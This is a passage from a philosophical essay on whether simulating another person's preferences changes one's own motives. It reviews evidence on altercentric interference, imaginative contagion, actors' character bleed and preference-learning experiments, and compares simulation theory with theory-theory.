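Premise 4 needs separate evidence, and De Vignemont and Mercier argue that simulation theory at least allows for errors in this direction. They describe two ways such errors could arise. Clara might lose the tag that marks the pretend impatience as Frank's and take it for her own. They compare this to emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's anxiety without realising where it came from. Or the tag might stay in place, but Clara might use the wrong input in her own decision-making and choose by Frank's discount rate, even though she would correctly say that it was his. They compare this second error to that of a soldier who thinks a night attack is a bad idea but acts on his officer's belief that it is a good one.

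The best-known evidence that something like this happens comes from *altercentric interference*, in which another person's viewpoint slows or distorts one's own judgement. In *Seeing it their way*, Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2010) showed participants a room with red discs on its walls and a human avatar standing in it, sometimes with its back to some of the discs. Participants took longer to report how many discs they themselves could see when the avatar could see a different number. They also made more errors in the two experiments in which they sometimes had to report how many discs the avatar could see. In the third experiment they never had to do this, and only a small delay remained.

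The delay need not involve mindreading. The avatar faces one way, and a participant who glances in that direction may notice those discs first. In *Avatars and Arrows*, Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow, which cannot see, and found that it also slowed people down. Researchers call this explanation submentalising because it attributes the effect to general processes such as attention. *Submentalising* reports that participants in the original version of the task were 77 milliseconds slower when the avatar saw a different number of discs than they did, but that the delay vanished in a modified version.

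Blocking the avatar's view should show whether participants track what it sees or only the direction it faces, since it would still face the same way. *Beyond Avatars and Arrows* describes an experiment in which Furlanetto and colleagues (2016) gave the avatar coloured goggles that participants believed to be either transparent or opaque. The interference appeared only when participants believed the avatar could see, which suggests they were tracking its viewpoint. But Conway and colleagues (2017) did not find this result either when they repeated the experiment exactly or when they varied it.

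Response times can show only that people found a judgement harder. A more direct test is whether somebody else's false belief affects what a person does. Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, ran this test using a trough of sand. A participant and a second person watched an experimenter bury a ball. The second person then left the room, and the experimenter moved the ball 50 centimetres while the participant watched. When the second person came back, the participant had to mark where the ball was. On comparison trials, the second person saw the move before leaving, so their belief was true.

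In one condition of the first experiment, participants' marks were about a centimetre nearer the old location when the second person falsely believed the ball was still there. Another condition had participants consider that person's physical perspective, which was meant to strengthen the effect, but there was no such difference. A second experiment with 34 new participants again found a bias of about a centimetre. For the third, Samuel and colleagues recruited more people and hid the ball's movement, expecting a stronger bias in people who didn't know where it was, but found no bias.

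They conclude that adults are more likely to represent other people's beliefs than to simulate them. Even the bias in the first two experiments, about a fiftieth of the distance the ball had moved, would not have required simulation. A participant who predicted that the other person would reach for the old location might have drifted that way because the predicted movement interfered with her own. In that case, the other person's predicted action would have affected her movement without the other person's belief affecting her own.

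Interference in a sandbox task also doesn't have to be social. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) devised their own sandbox measure and found interference in both directions, but it was equally strong in the social and non-social conditions. Research on chimpanzees provides better support for premise 4. Samuel and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lurz and others, in which chimpanzees searched for food nearer to where another agent believed it to be, but only when that belief was false.

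De Vignemont and Mercier also raise an evolutionary difficulty. If other people's beliefs slipped into one's own as often as egocentric errors occur, people would be easy to mislead, and natural selection should have worked against this slippage. The same applies to motives, since a woman who took on the desires of everybody she had to predict would soon be serving her rivals' ends. This counts strongly against large and frequent spillover, but a shift as small as Clara's might do too little harm for selection to remove it.

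### Imaginative contagion

Research on imagination in general also supports Premise 4. Gendler's *Imaginative contagion* (2006) collects cases in which imagining something has effects one would expect only from perceiving or believing it. Her examples involve visual imagery, motor imagery, fictional emotions and social priming. She thinks such cases are more common than philosophers have recognised.

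The examples vary considerably in how closely they resemble spillover. Picturing an object vividly can make a faint real one harder to see, and exercising a muscle only in imagination can make it somewhat stronger. These effects show that imagining shares resources with seeing and moving, but they don't involve modelling another person. Fictional emotion comes closer to motivation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imagination, someone who imagines a monster in a closet hesitates to open the door. Her reluctance is real and began in imagination, but it is her own response to the monster rather than one copied from someone else.

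Social priming would be the closest match, since people in these experiments supposedly become more like the kind of person they have been thinking about. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly after handling words associated with old age. Two years later Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people answered more general-knowledge questions correctly after imagining a typical professor. But Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the slow walking in 2012 when they timed it automatically, and in 2018 a joint replication by 23 laboratories found no benefit from thinking about professors. Imagery and emotion still support Gendler's general point, but these failed replications remove the examples that would have helped premise 4 most.

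In *Belief and pretense*, Blaauw (2006) replies to Gendler by asking what follows if contagion is real. By contagion he means imagining that affects belief or something like it. He argues that philosophers would have to revise their accounts of imagination and of which mechanisms form beliefs, since imagining would be one of them. This makes contagion more important for the theory of knowledge but weakens its link to motives. A mechanism that turned imagined beliefs into real ones might leave Clara believing that £20 would arrive next month, without making her any less willing to wait for it.

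The other arguments that imagination tends to leak are also mainly about belief. In *Imagination and delusion*, Levy thinks that imaginings are liable to become beliefs, partly because there is evidence that merely entertaining a thought inclines people to accept it. De Vignemont and Mercier note that later experiments found this only where people knew little about the subject and the information hardly mattered to them. Levy also mentions people who claim to channel spirits. Some manuals for beginners tell them to set aside the question of whether they are producing the voices themselves, and he infers that channellers may start by pretending and end by believing.

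A change in someone's attitudes after imagining may not mean that quarantine has failed. Fisher (2023), in *Self-Involving Imagination*, distinguishes contagion from what he calls *export*, in which a person adopts an imagined attitude because she finds it fitting. Clara might imagine Frank's life, decide that he is right to enjoy his money while he can, and become less patient as a result. Premise 4 requires that his impatience affect her whether or not she finds it fitting, and measuring her k before and after would not distinguish contagion from export.

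### Actors and habit

Actors provide the most vivid evidence for premise 5. Some describe "character bleed", in which parts of a role stay with them after the performance. Jim Carrey played the comedian Andy Kaufman in the film *Man on the Moon*, and *The Imagination Box* (Liao and Doggett, 2014) quotes a friend who said that Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of shooting. The friend added that Carrey would afterwards wake up as Tony Clifton, one of Kaufman's alter egos, and had a hard time shaking him off.

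In *Infectious Imagination*, Fisher distinguishes two kinds of contagion in actors. In *immediate contagion*, a state from the performance continues afterwards. The writer Isaac Butler, who acted in college, would stare at his dorm-room wall for hours after a show, trying to get back to normal. In *delayed contagion*, the role returns after the actor has left it behind. A theatre student called Allen caught himself crossing the campus with his character's walk and bad attitude to everything he saw.

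Fisher explains immediate contagion by the actor's behaviour. Ordinary imagining has no direct connection to action, but an actor moves and speaks as his character would, so the imagined state comes to work much like a real one and is harder to drop. Fisher explains delayed contagion by habit. Allen had rehearsed the walk until he did it without thinking, and Fisher suggests that people can form habits of thought by the same kind of repetition. Only delayed contagion gives premise 5 much support, because a bad mood that wears off overnight barely outlasts the simulation.

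But if Fisher is right, actors are a poor guide to ordinary mindreading. Clara imagines Frank's impatience for a few seconds and never acts on it. Her decision-making runs off-line, whereas an actor acts out his character's decisions every night for weeks. People who spend years predicting the same person, such as a spouse or a business rival, do repeat the simulation. But they may only get into the habit of seeing quickly what that person will want, which would improve their predictions without making them want it too.

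Philosophers disagree about what happens to actors like Carrey. Susanna Schellenberg argued in 2013 that imagination and belief lie on a continuum, and that a deeply immersed actor moves towards belief. Leakage would then be a matter of degree. Liao and Doggett object that immersion changes what a person has in mind as well as her attitude to it. In their example, a mother reluctantly joins her daughter's game of cops and robbers. At first she believes that she is a mother pretending to be a cop. Once she is absorbed in the game, she imagines that she is a cop, but she never believes it.

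They also caution that an immersed actor who answers "Andy Kaufman" when asked his name may take the question to be part of the game. His apparent new belief may be pretence that has continued where nobody expected it. The same could be true of an apparent new desire, and it is rarely possible to tell from actors' stories, which are often told years afterwards. Schellenberg's continuum would not help with desires in any case, because she denies that imagination has any counterpart of desire.

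### Whether motives leak

Premise 6 has the least evidence. Altercentric interference concerns what people see and believe, and Gendler's best cases concern imagery and emotion. Experiments on perspective-taking have found changes in how people describe themselves, but these changes are not enough to establish premise 6.

One argument for premise 6 is that pretend desires may already be partly real. Luke Roelofs (2023), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people are often in states somewhere between a genuine desire and a pretend one. If so, a pretend desire could become a motive by becoming more like a genuine desire, without changing into a different kind of state. But Roelofs proposed these intermediate states to explain why people find it hard to notice pretend desires in themselves, not because anyone had observed a pretend desire becoming real.

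Role-playing studies give the argument some experimental support. Fisher cites classic work from the 1950s in which people pretended to hold a view opposite to their own, made a statement in favour of it, and afterwards moved towards it. Their attitudes did change, but a more likely explanation than simulation is that, as Levy notes, people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit behaviour they regard as voluntary. Someone who hears herself praise a dull task has a reason to find it less dull, whether or not she has imagined being a person who likes it.

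David Velleman describes a smoker who pretends to be a non-smoker with no craving for cigarettes, until the pretence comes true. That would be a lasting change of desire, but the smoker wants to stop from the beginning and keeps up the pretence for that purpose. He also isn't imagining anyone in particular, so his new indifference to cigarettes doesn't come from another person. The case suggests that sustained imagining can change a motive when the person's other motives support the change.

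Fisher himself thinks that imagined attitudes rarely leak, if they ever do. People who imagine wanting to murder someone while playing a violent video game do not then want to do it. The effects researchers have reported are much subtler, such as a tendency to complete word fragments as aggressive words. Fisher proposes two safeguards. In *imaginative resistance*, people balk at imagining themselves with attitudes they find abhorrent. In *active quarantine*, they imagine having such an attitude but take care not to keep it. A detective who has to think like a killer must do without the resistance and rely on quarantine. Drama therapists encourage quarantine by having patients take off a mask or costume, or name the differences between themselves and the role.

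Both safeguards depend on people recognising an attitude as one they don't want. Clara has no moral objection to imagining that she would rather have £15 today, and the thought wouldn't put her on her guard. The fact that gamers don't become murderers is therefore weak evidence that a preference like this one wouldn't leak. If simulated motives leak at all, the ones most likely to do so are mild and morally neutral, such as a taste for risk or the impatience that Mona Garvert and colleagues studied in 2015, and a person could pick up a little of either without noticing.

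## What theory-theory predicts and what could tell the two apart

If Clara predicts Frank's choices from general knowledge about impatient people, the first premise of the argument for spillover is false. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the mistakes people make about each other to find out whether people use general knowledge or simulation. Some of these mistakes favour theory-theory, but studying mistakes has turned out to be a poor way to decide between the two accounts.

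### The case for theory-theory

Theory-theory is hardest to refute when it assumes little about the knowledge people use. Goldman doubted that children learn a theory of mind at home, since few mothers recite principles about belief and desire. Stich and Nichols reply that few mothers recite the rules of grammar either, yet children learn them. Theory-theory also doesn't require that what children learn about the mind contain strict laws.

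Economy, the main argument for simulation, is also weaker than it looks. A simulator doesn't have to store a theory of decision-making, but she needs extra equipment to produce pretend inputs and take her decision-making off-line. A theorist can apply her theory with ordinary reasoning. Goldman answered that everyone needs the off-line equipment anyway, to make conditional plans. A driver whose friends haven't chosen a restaurant yet can plan the best route to each option, and Goldman thinks he does this by pretending to have that destination as his goal. Stich and Nichols object that Goldman is assuming what he has to prove, because the driver may simply be working out the best route, as an engineer works out the best way to build a bridge.

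Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, also supports theory-theory with evidence from child development. Two-year-olds reason accurately about desires that differ from their own, but they take at least another year to do the same with beliefs. They already have both beliefs and desires, so if they needed only their own minds as a model, they should presumably manage both at about the same age. Saxe infers that children acquire the concept of belief later. A simulationist could answer that pretending to want something is easier than pretending that the world is different from how one knows it to be. Even if Saxe is right, the delay concerns belief, and the argument for spillover requires only that people simulate desires.

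### Predicting a quirk one shares

In 1992 Stich and Nichols proposed a test based on psychological quirks that most people have but don't know about. If Clara predicts Frank's behavior with a theory that omits such a quirk, her prediction will be wrong. If she uses her own decision-making instead, her ignorance shouldn't matter, because she has the quirk too and it should affect her pretend decision. An ability is *cognitively penetrable*, in their sense, if what a person knows about the subject affects how well she exercises it. They argued that prediction should be cognitively penetrable if theory-theory is true and impenetrable if simulation theory is.

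Stich and Nichols took their main example from a 1975 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer. She sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office a few days before the Super Bowl. Only some buyers could choose their ticket. The day before the game, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. On average, buyers who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 and the rest wanted $1.96. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to a group of undergraduates, the students predicted no significant difference.

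Paul Harris and Goldman objected that this was an unfair test of simulation. Langer's buyers had each been in only one condition and had owned their tickets for days, whereas the students heard about both conditions within a minute or two. Nichols, Stich and colleagues therefore ran a new version, reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They gave 30 people a ticket for a $30 lottery and let half of them choose theirs from three. After a five-minute grammar task, they offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $6.29 on average and the others for $1.60, so the effect did not depend on owning the ticket for days.

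The experimenters then made two tapes of an actor going through the same procedure. The tapes differed only in whether he chose his ticket. The 38 observers who watched him choose predicted an average price of $7.82, and the 39 who watched him receive a ticket predicted $9.37. The difference was not statistically significant. A few observers gave implausibly high figures. Without the predictions above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47, which also did not differ significantly.

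Nichols and colleagues argue that simulation theory can explain a mistaken prediction in only two ways: either the predictor's decision-making differs from the other person's, or she has given it the wrong pretend inputs. The observers came from the same population as the people they were predicting, and they watched the actor up to the moment he had to name his price. Those who were interviewed remembered whether he had chosen his ticket.

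The result is weaker evidence than it appears. With the extreme answers excluded, the observers' predictions differed in the right direction, by about a quarter of the real gap. A study of this size with such scattered answers could easily miss a modest effect. Stich and Nichols also acknowledge that Kühberger and colleagues questioned in 1995 whether Langer's finding could be replicated.

Their other main example is the *endowment effect*, in which people who own something want more money for it than others would accept in its place. In a 1995 study, George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let participants examine an engraved mug, imagine owning it and say what they would sell it for. They then gave the participants real mugs and offered to buy the mugs back, and the participants asked for more than they had predicted. The participants were predicting their own choices a few minutes ahead, so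 their decision-making can hardly have differed from that of the person they were simulating. They underestimated their price because imagining that they owned the mug did not make them as attached to it as owning it did.

### The wrong pretend inputs

Simulationists have usually replied that predictors go wrong because they feed the wrong pretend inputs into the simulation. Harris applied this reply to experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues, who told people that a test showed they were unusually good or bad at a task. The experimenters later explained that the results were fake, but many participants went on believing them. Students who heard about the experiment usually failed to predict this. Harris pointed out that they had learned about the test and its debunking together, so they couldn't easily imagine having trusted the results in between.

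This reply suggests a fair experiment, in which predictors hear about the test and learn an hour or so later that it was bogus. When Stich and Nichols tried this informally with a handful of students, most still got it wrong. Günter Bierbrauer had already run a more elaborate experiment in 1973, based on Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which 26 of 40 participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. Bierbrauer's observers watched an exact re-enactment of one participant obeying to the end, and in some conditions also played the participant's part, but they still greatly underestimated how many others would obey.

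A simulationist could always blame a wrong prediction on some further difference between the pretend inputs and the real ones. Stich and Nichols argue that this makes simulation theory untestable unless its defenders say in advance which features of a situation the inputs must match. They also point out that pretend inputs are never exactly like real ones, so a simulationist who blames every wrong prediction on small differences has to explain why people usually predict each other correctly.

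Perner describes an experiment to check the inputs directly. In the story, John puts chocolates on the top shelf and goes out, and somebody moves them to the bottom shelf. Perner and a colleague asked 30 children, aged about five, where John would say the chocolates were, and 70 per cent correctly answered the top shelf. But only 33 per cent realised that John would say he knew where they were, and only 37 per cent that his friend Mary would say so too. A child who answered the shelf question by imagining being John should also have been able to say, as John, that she knew. Gordon suggested that the children thought John had doubts. Perner replied that older children should then have made the mistake more often, because they understand uncertainty better, but the younger children made it more often.

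This is good evidence that the children were not simulating John when they judged what he would claim to know. It doesn't show how they would have predicted what he wanted or decided.

### Errors that lean one way

Saxe's *argument from error* relies on the direction of people's mistakes. When people draw where a rubber ring will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide, many draw a curved path, and almost nobody draws one that curves the opposite way. They seem to be applying a false theory of motion. Someone who slid a toy ring down a scale model would also make mistakes, but Saxe thinks these would scatter evenly around the right answer. This comparison is a little unfair to simulation theory, because egocentric errors also lean one way and Saxe accepts that simulation can explain some of them. Errors that lean towards neither the truth nor the predictor's own perspective are difficult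 for simulation theory to explain.

Ted Ruffman found that young children make an error that simulation doesn't predict. A child and an adult watched someone move a bead, under cover, into a bag from a dish of red and green beads. The child knew that the bead was green, but the adult did not. If the child had simulated the adult, she should have said that the adult didn't know the colour, or perhaps that the adult thought it was green, if her own knowledge had affected the simulation. Most of the children said that the adult thought it was red. None said yellow, the colour of the beads in a second dish, so they weren't guessing. Saxe concludes that they were applying the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

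Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in the marriage, and what their spouses would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Undergraduates who had never met the couples expected this even more strongly. A wife who used her own way of assigning credit as a model of her husband's should have expected him to be as even-handed as she was. The spouses were probably relying instead on the common opinion that other people flatter themselves.

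Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, reply that people do not simulate one another's biases because they do not feel the emotional pull of the situation that triggers those biases. The 14 Yale students who predicted the results of Milgram's experiment, none of whom expected more than 3 per cent of people to obey to the end, were thinking calmly, with no experimenter giving them orders, so the tendency to conform played no part in their simulations. Short and Riggs explain the children's answers about the bead differently, by combining simulation with limits on how much children can process. They mean their account of biases to cover excessive cynicism as well, but it is harder to apply to the couples. Leaving a bias out of a simulation would explain why someone failed to predict it, but the couples predicted a bias that did not exist.

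Heal had earlier defended simulation theory in a similar way. She first showed that a simulation can be cognitively penetrable. Suppose someone is predicting whether a devout Catholic will take a job at a hospital that performs abortions. A false belief about what Catholics think would give the predictor the wrong pretend inputs, a bad mood could distort their reasoning, and a friend's forecast might lead them to ignore the result. Stich and Nichols accepted this, and Heal conceded that such effects probably did not explain the errors in their experiments. She relied instead on her view that people simulate only rational steps, and argued that an effect like Langer's is not rational enough to be simulated.

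Stich and Nichols object that this standard is too elastic. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two men who reach the airport half an hour late. One hears that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. In their study, 96 per cent of participants said the second man would be more upset. That reaction is no more rational than wanting more money for a lottery ticket because one chose it, yet people predict it easily. Stich and Nichols suggest that Heal should drop the reference to rationality and say only that some mental mechanisms respond to pretend inputs and others respond only to real ones, but nobody can tell in advance which mechanisms are which.

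A simulationist who accepts this suggestion can explain any error after the fact by attributing it to a mechanism that pretend inputs cannot drive. But a theory-theorist can do the same by saying that the theory people use is wrong or incomplete, as Stich and Nichols admit. The charge of being untestable therefore applies to both sides if the only evidence is that people make mistakes. Nichols and Stich later partly gave up the argument from error. They noticed that people are bad at predicting biased decisions but good at predicting ordinary inferences, and presumed that simulation produces the accurate predictions and something else produces the inaccurate ones. Saxe objects that a rough theory can also be right most of the time.

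The more a simulationist relies on differences between pretend and real inputs to explain bad predictions, the less reason she has to expect spillover, where a simulated desire acts like a real one. If pretend inputs don't trigger a person's biases or strong emotions, they may not affect her own preferences either. Loewenstein and Adler's participants imagined owning a mug without becoming as attached to it as real owners do, and Clara might imagine Frank's impatience without feeling it as strongly as he does.

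### Imagining a suspension bridge

Dennett's remark about imagining oneself as a suspension bridge leads to the *collapse argument* that if simulating a person is also just a way of applying a theory, there is no difference between simulation theory and theory-theory to test. Goldman and Heal replied that other people, unlike bridges, are similar enough to the simulator that she can use her own mind as the model.

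Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that the simulator must then assume that other people are like her. This assumption presumably comes from a general principle, such as that human beings are psychologically similar, so she is using a theory after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that a simulation can work because two people are alike, even if the simulator has no belief about the likeness, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure and not because of any knowledge of chemistry.

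The reply is convincing about how a simulation works but less so about when people use one. Someone who imagines herself facing her cousin's problem but consults a manual when her boiler breaks probably has some idea of which of them is like her. She uses this idea to choose a method, not to predict what her cousin will do, so it doesn't turn the simulation into a theory.

Dennett is still right about some of what people call imagining. Nichols and colleagues distinguish off-line simulation from *information-based simulation*, such as a computer model of a Yellowstone forest fire that contains equations for wind, moisture and tree density. Clara could do something similar by imagining Frank's day step by step and asking herself at each point what impatient people generally do. She might feel that she was putting herself in his place, but every step would come from her beliefs about such people.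 So asking participants in an experiment to imagine being someone else does not ensure that they simulate that person off-line, which is the kind of simulation that matters for spillover.

### Spillover without simulation

Modelling other people could change one's own motives even if theory-theory is right, though the theory at first seems to predict that it won't. If Clara learns that Frank is impatient, she gains a fact about him, just as she would by learning his height. But this fact could affect her own impatience without any simulation in at least three ways: she could treat his choices as evidence, his likely response could come to mind as she makes her own choice, or she could revise her opinion of herself.

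Frank walks past two nearer cafés to reach the Central, and Clara concludes that he must really like the beer there. She takes this as evidence that the beer is probably good, and begins to want one. This is a borderline case of spillover because she had to work out what Frank wanted, whereas someone who trusted his praise of the beer would not. An experimenter could easily mistake it for leakage from a simulation.

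Impatience can spread in the same way. If Frank takes £15 now instead of £20 in 30 days, he may have some reason to doubt that the later payment will arrive. Suppose Clara treats her own discount rate and his as two independent estimates of how steeply it is sensible to discount a delay. The usual way to combine such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which measures how unreliable it is:

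weight on Frank's rate = (1 / his variance) / (1 / his variance + 1 / her variance)

If she considers his judgement nine times as unreliable as hers, the weight on his rate is (1/9) / (1/9 + 1), or one tenth. Her k then shifts by the same amount on a log scale as in the earlier example, where the cause was leakage, and she too takes the £15. The two causes have different effects only if something changes her opinion of his judgement. If she decides that he is a fool about money, the weight falls to nearly zero, whereas the effect of a leaked desire should not depend on whether she thinks the desire wise.

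A thought about what Frank would do might influence Clara's own choice simply because it is accessible, meaning that it is in her mind when she chooses. Smith and Mackie's (2016) RICOR model, named after their paper *Representation and Incorporation of Close Others' Responses*, describes this process in two stages. People first represent how others respond or would respond, often without meaning to, and these representations then affect their own responses.

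The second stage works by parallel constraint satisfaction. In a simple version, thoughts, feelings and possible actions form a network, in which linked items can activate each other if they fit together and suppress each other if they conflict. The network settles into the pattern that best fits all the links, and the person gives whichever response is then most active. If Clara has just worked out that Frank would take the money now, "take the money now" is already somewhat active when her own turn comes. The response need not be marked as Frank's, and she would have to make an effort to trace it back to him.

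Smith and Mackie constantly describe people as "simulating" one another, but they use the word for any representation of an unobserved response. Such a representation can come from a stereotype, from knowing a brother-in-law's taste in cars, or from knowing that children generally enjoy birthday parties. A theory-theorist can accept all of this. Smith and Mackie also cite experiments in which people seem to represent a partner's movements with the system that controls their own, which is closer to what simulation theory claims. The first stage of their model is therefore compatible with either account, and the second requires only that the two people's responses have a similar format.

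Some of their evidence suggests that distrust does not always prevent this influence. In a 2006 study by Han, Olson and Fazio, people learned good or bad things about Pokémon characters and then overheard a child, who knew none of this, say the opposite. The child's remarks still affected an implicit measure of their attitudes, taken without asking for their opinions directly. An experiment by Huh and colleagues (2014) is weaker evidence. Participants saw someone choose one of two teas with labels only in Korean, and then chose one for themselves. They were more influenced if the other person had left the room, so they were not copying to please anyone. But someone who couldn't read the labels had good reason to treat another person's choice as evidence about the teas.

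Smith and Mackie acknowledge that most of the studies they review were not designed to test the steps of their model. They also rely heavily on theories of priming, the field in which the slow-walking and professor studies failed to replicate. If the model is right, the influence should be greatest when people respond quickly or without reflection and when they feel close to the other person. It should be as strong in private as in public, and it should be brief, since thoughts that come to mind usually fade.

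One way it could last is through false memory. In a 2010 study by Lindner and colleagues, people watched a video of someone performing simple actions, such as shaking a bottle. Two weeks later, they sometimes falsely remembered performing the actions themselves. If Clara similarly came to remember Frank's choices as her own, she would have false evidence about what she is like.

Such evidence would matter if people learn about their own minds in much the way they learn about other people's. Daryl Bem observed in the late 1960s that people explaining their own actions often made the same mistakes as observers who had only read about those actions. According to Saxe, Bem concluded that people explain their own behaviour with the same theory they use to explain other people's. Gopnik argued in 1993 that people infer their own beliefs and desires, even though they seem to observe them directly.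 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers similarly argues that a creature can introspect its own mental states only if it can also represent those of others.

On this view, learning about Frank could change Clara's idea of herself. She might decide that people in general are less willing to wait than she had thought, and that she probably is too. This would affect how she filled in a questionnaire, but it would affect her choices only if she asked herself what sort of person she was before making them, which is more likely when the choice is hypothetical or unfamiliar. Loewenstein and Adler's participants misjudged what a mug would be worth to them, but they did not act on that estimate when they had real mugs to sell. A change in someone's theory of herself is therefore weak evidence that her motives have changed.

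### What each account predicts

The table compares what each account implies about spillover. In the simulation column, I assume that simulated desires affect the simulator's own motives, because a simulationist who believes in perfect quarantine would expect no spillover in any row. The last column is for a hybrid account on which we simulate some people's desires and use theory to work out other people's.

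| What varies | Simulation | Theory | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the target | More spillover from similar people, if they are easier to simulate | More from similar people, because their choices are better evidence and come to mind more readily | More from similar people, for all these reasons |
| Distrust of the target's judgement | Little difference, as long as the person still simulates him | No spillover through evidence; some through accessibility, mainly in quick responses | Less spillover, but some remains for people she simulates |
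| Modelling a machine | None if she predicts it from its program; some if she imagines having its goals | Some if she thinks the machine chooses well; otherwise little | Depends on which method she uses |
| Learning the same choices without attributing preferences | None | None through evidence about what someone values; some if practice makes a response more accessible | Only what practice produces |
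| Duration | Brief if a pretend desire lingers; lasting if the simulation changes stored values | Brief through accessibility; lasting through evidence or self-theory, until she changes her mind | Either |

Greater spillover from similar people fits every account, so it isn't specific evidence for simulation. A lasting effect also fits every account, unless the experimenter can remove the reasons for it. For example, she could tell participants afterwards that Frank had chosen by tossing a coin. A change based on evidence should then disappear, but this test is imperfect, because people in Ross's experiments kept their beliefs after learning that the evidence was bogus.

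Leakage is much easier to tell apart from evidence when Clara distrusts Frank's judgment. If her real choices moved towards his even though she thought he was foolish about money, she would probably not be treating him as a guide. Accessibility could still explain the shift, so the experimenter should give her time to think and test her again after a delay.

A machine makes a useful comparison if people believe that it chooses well but does not want anything. They would then have evidence that favours following it, but would see it as having no desires to simulate. Telling participants that they are predicting a computer is not enough, because people readily treat objects as having minds. In experiments that Smith and Mackie describe, people watched triangles appear to tease each other or dance together, and a moving triangle's point of view then interfered with their judgements.

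The most basic test compares people who learn to predict when Frank takes the earlier sum with people who learn the same sequence of answers as the output of a sorting rule. If both groups became equally impatient, practice with the answers would be enough to explain the change, and the result would not be evidence about mindreading. If only the first group changed, the cause could be either simulation or treating Frank's choices as evidence. To distinguish these, the experimenter would still have to vary how much participants trusted Frank.

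None of these comparisons directly shows whether people use their own decision-making to predict others. To test this, Stich and Nichols suggested studying people whose decision-making is impaired. If a patient made bizarre decisions but predicted other people's normally, she would probably be using a theory or a duplicate mechanism. If her mistakes about others matched the changes in her own decisions, she would probably be using the same mechanism for both. They also proposed using brain imaging to see whether the same region is active when people make decisions and when they predict other people's. Overlapping activity would be weaker evidence than matching impairments, since a region can contain separate mechanisms.

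## Experiments on learning another person's preferences

The closest tests of whether simulating another person's motives changes one's own all have much the same design. Participants make a series of choices for themselves, learn what someone else would choose, and then choose for themselves again. If their later choices have moved towards the other person's, modelling that person may be the cause.

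### Choosing for a partner

In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) used this plan to study impatience. They gave 27 volunteers 100 choices between a smaller sum of money that day and a larger sum later, and estimated each person's discount rate, k, with the formula from Clara's example. The volunteers then made similar choices on behalf of a partner, and found out each time whether the partner had chosen the same option. This stage ended when they got 85 per cent of the last 20 choices right, or after 60 choices. Finally, they made another 200 choices, alternating between blocks of ten for themselves and ten for the partner.

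The volunteers believed that their partner was playing in a neighbouring room, but a computer program generated the partner's answers. The program added some random noise and used a discount rate one log unit above or below the volunteer's own, so both patient and impatient volunteers had a partner whose preferences clearly differed from theirs.

Garvert and colleagues measured each person's change as a fraction of the distance to the partner:

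shift = (log k after − log k before) / (log k of partner − log k before)

A shift of 0 means that the person's own rate did not change, and a shift of 1 means that it became the same as the partner's. On average, people shifted towards the partner (t = 3.06, p = 0.006). This result comes from the 22 people who remained after the experimenters excluded extreme values and anyone who thought the partner's rate was close to their own. For people in the latter group, dividing by a very small distance would have exaggerated any change.

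The volunteers' estimates of the partner's rate showed no significant bias towards their own rates, and did not drift that way later. They seem to have modelled the partner accurately even as their own rates moved towards his.

People's discount rates also shifted when the experimenters told them that the partner was a computer (t = 3.89, p < 0.001). To test whether practice with the partner's answers alone could cause the shift, Garvert and colleagues turned the task into a sorting problem. Each choice appeared as a dot on a graph whose axes showed the delay and the ratio of the larger sum to the smaller. Participants had to learn where an invisible line separated the dots needing one answer from those needing the other. They had no preferences to model, and their discount rates did not shift (t = 0.61, p = 0.55). The experimenters concluded that the shift depends on simulating another agent's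 preferences.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one task and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the tasks differ, and the main paper reports no direct test of the difference. Dividing each t by the square root of the number of people gives the average shift in standard deviations, which is about 0.65 for the human partner, 0.81 for the computer and 0.12 for the sorting task. If separate groups did the tasks and their shifts were equally variable, the difference from the sorting task would have a t of about 1.8 for the human partner, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and about 2.4 for the computer, which is above it.

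The sorting task removed both the partner's preferences and any need to weigh money against a wait, for oneself or anybody else, since people only judged the position of dots. Sixty rounds of discounting money steeply might change how a person discounts it next, even if she attributes the steep rate to nobody. The result with the computer partner fits this possibility, since a program can follow a discounting rule without wanting anything. Garvert and colleagues trace the shift to people's use of "the very same discounting mechanism" on behalf of another agent, human or not. If they are right, the shift comes from reusing one's own decision-making, as one would expect from simulation theory, but it may not require mindreading.

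### A value code shared by self and partner

Nicolle and colleagues had already used the same kind of task in 2012. As Garvert and colleagues describe their findings, the same circuitry computes the values that a person and her partner each place on delayed rewards. It lies in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead where the two halves of the brain meet. Of the upper and lower parts of this region, one handled choices that the person was making and the other handled choices that she was only modelling, whoever the choices were for.

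This is the main evidence that the brain has an agent-independent value code. It also suggests that choosing on a partner's behalf is not purely off-line simulation. The participant acts on the partner's preferences when she picks an option and presses a button, a little like an actor acting on his character's preferences.

Overlapping activity in a brain region can still come from separate sets of neurons. Researchers can check for this using *repetition suppression*, the tendency of neurons to respond less when something engages them twice in quick succession. Suppose Clara judges what an offer is worth to her and then what it is worth to Frank. If the same neurons are involved in both judgments, the second response should be weaker than if each judgment involved different neurons.

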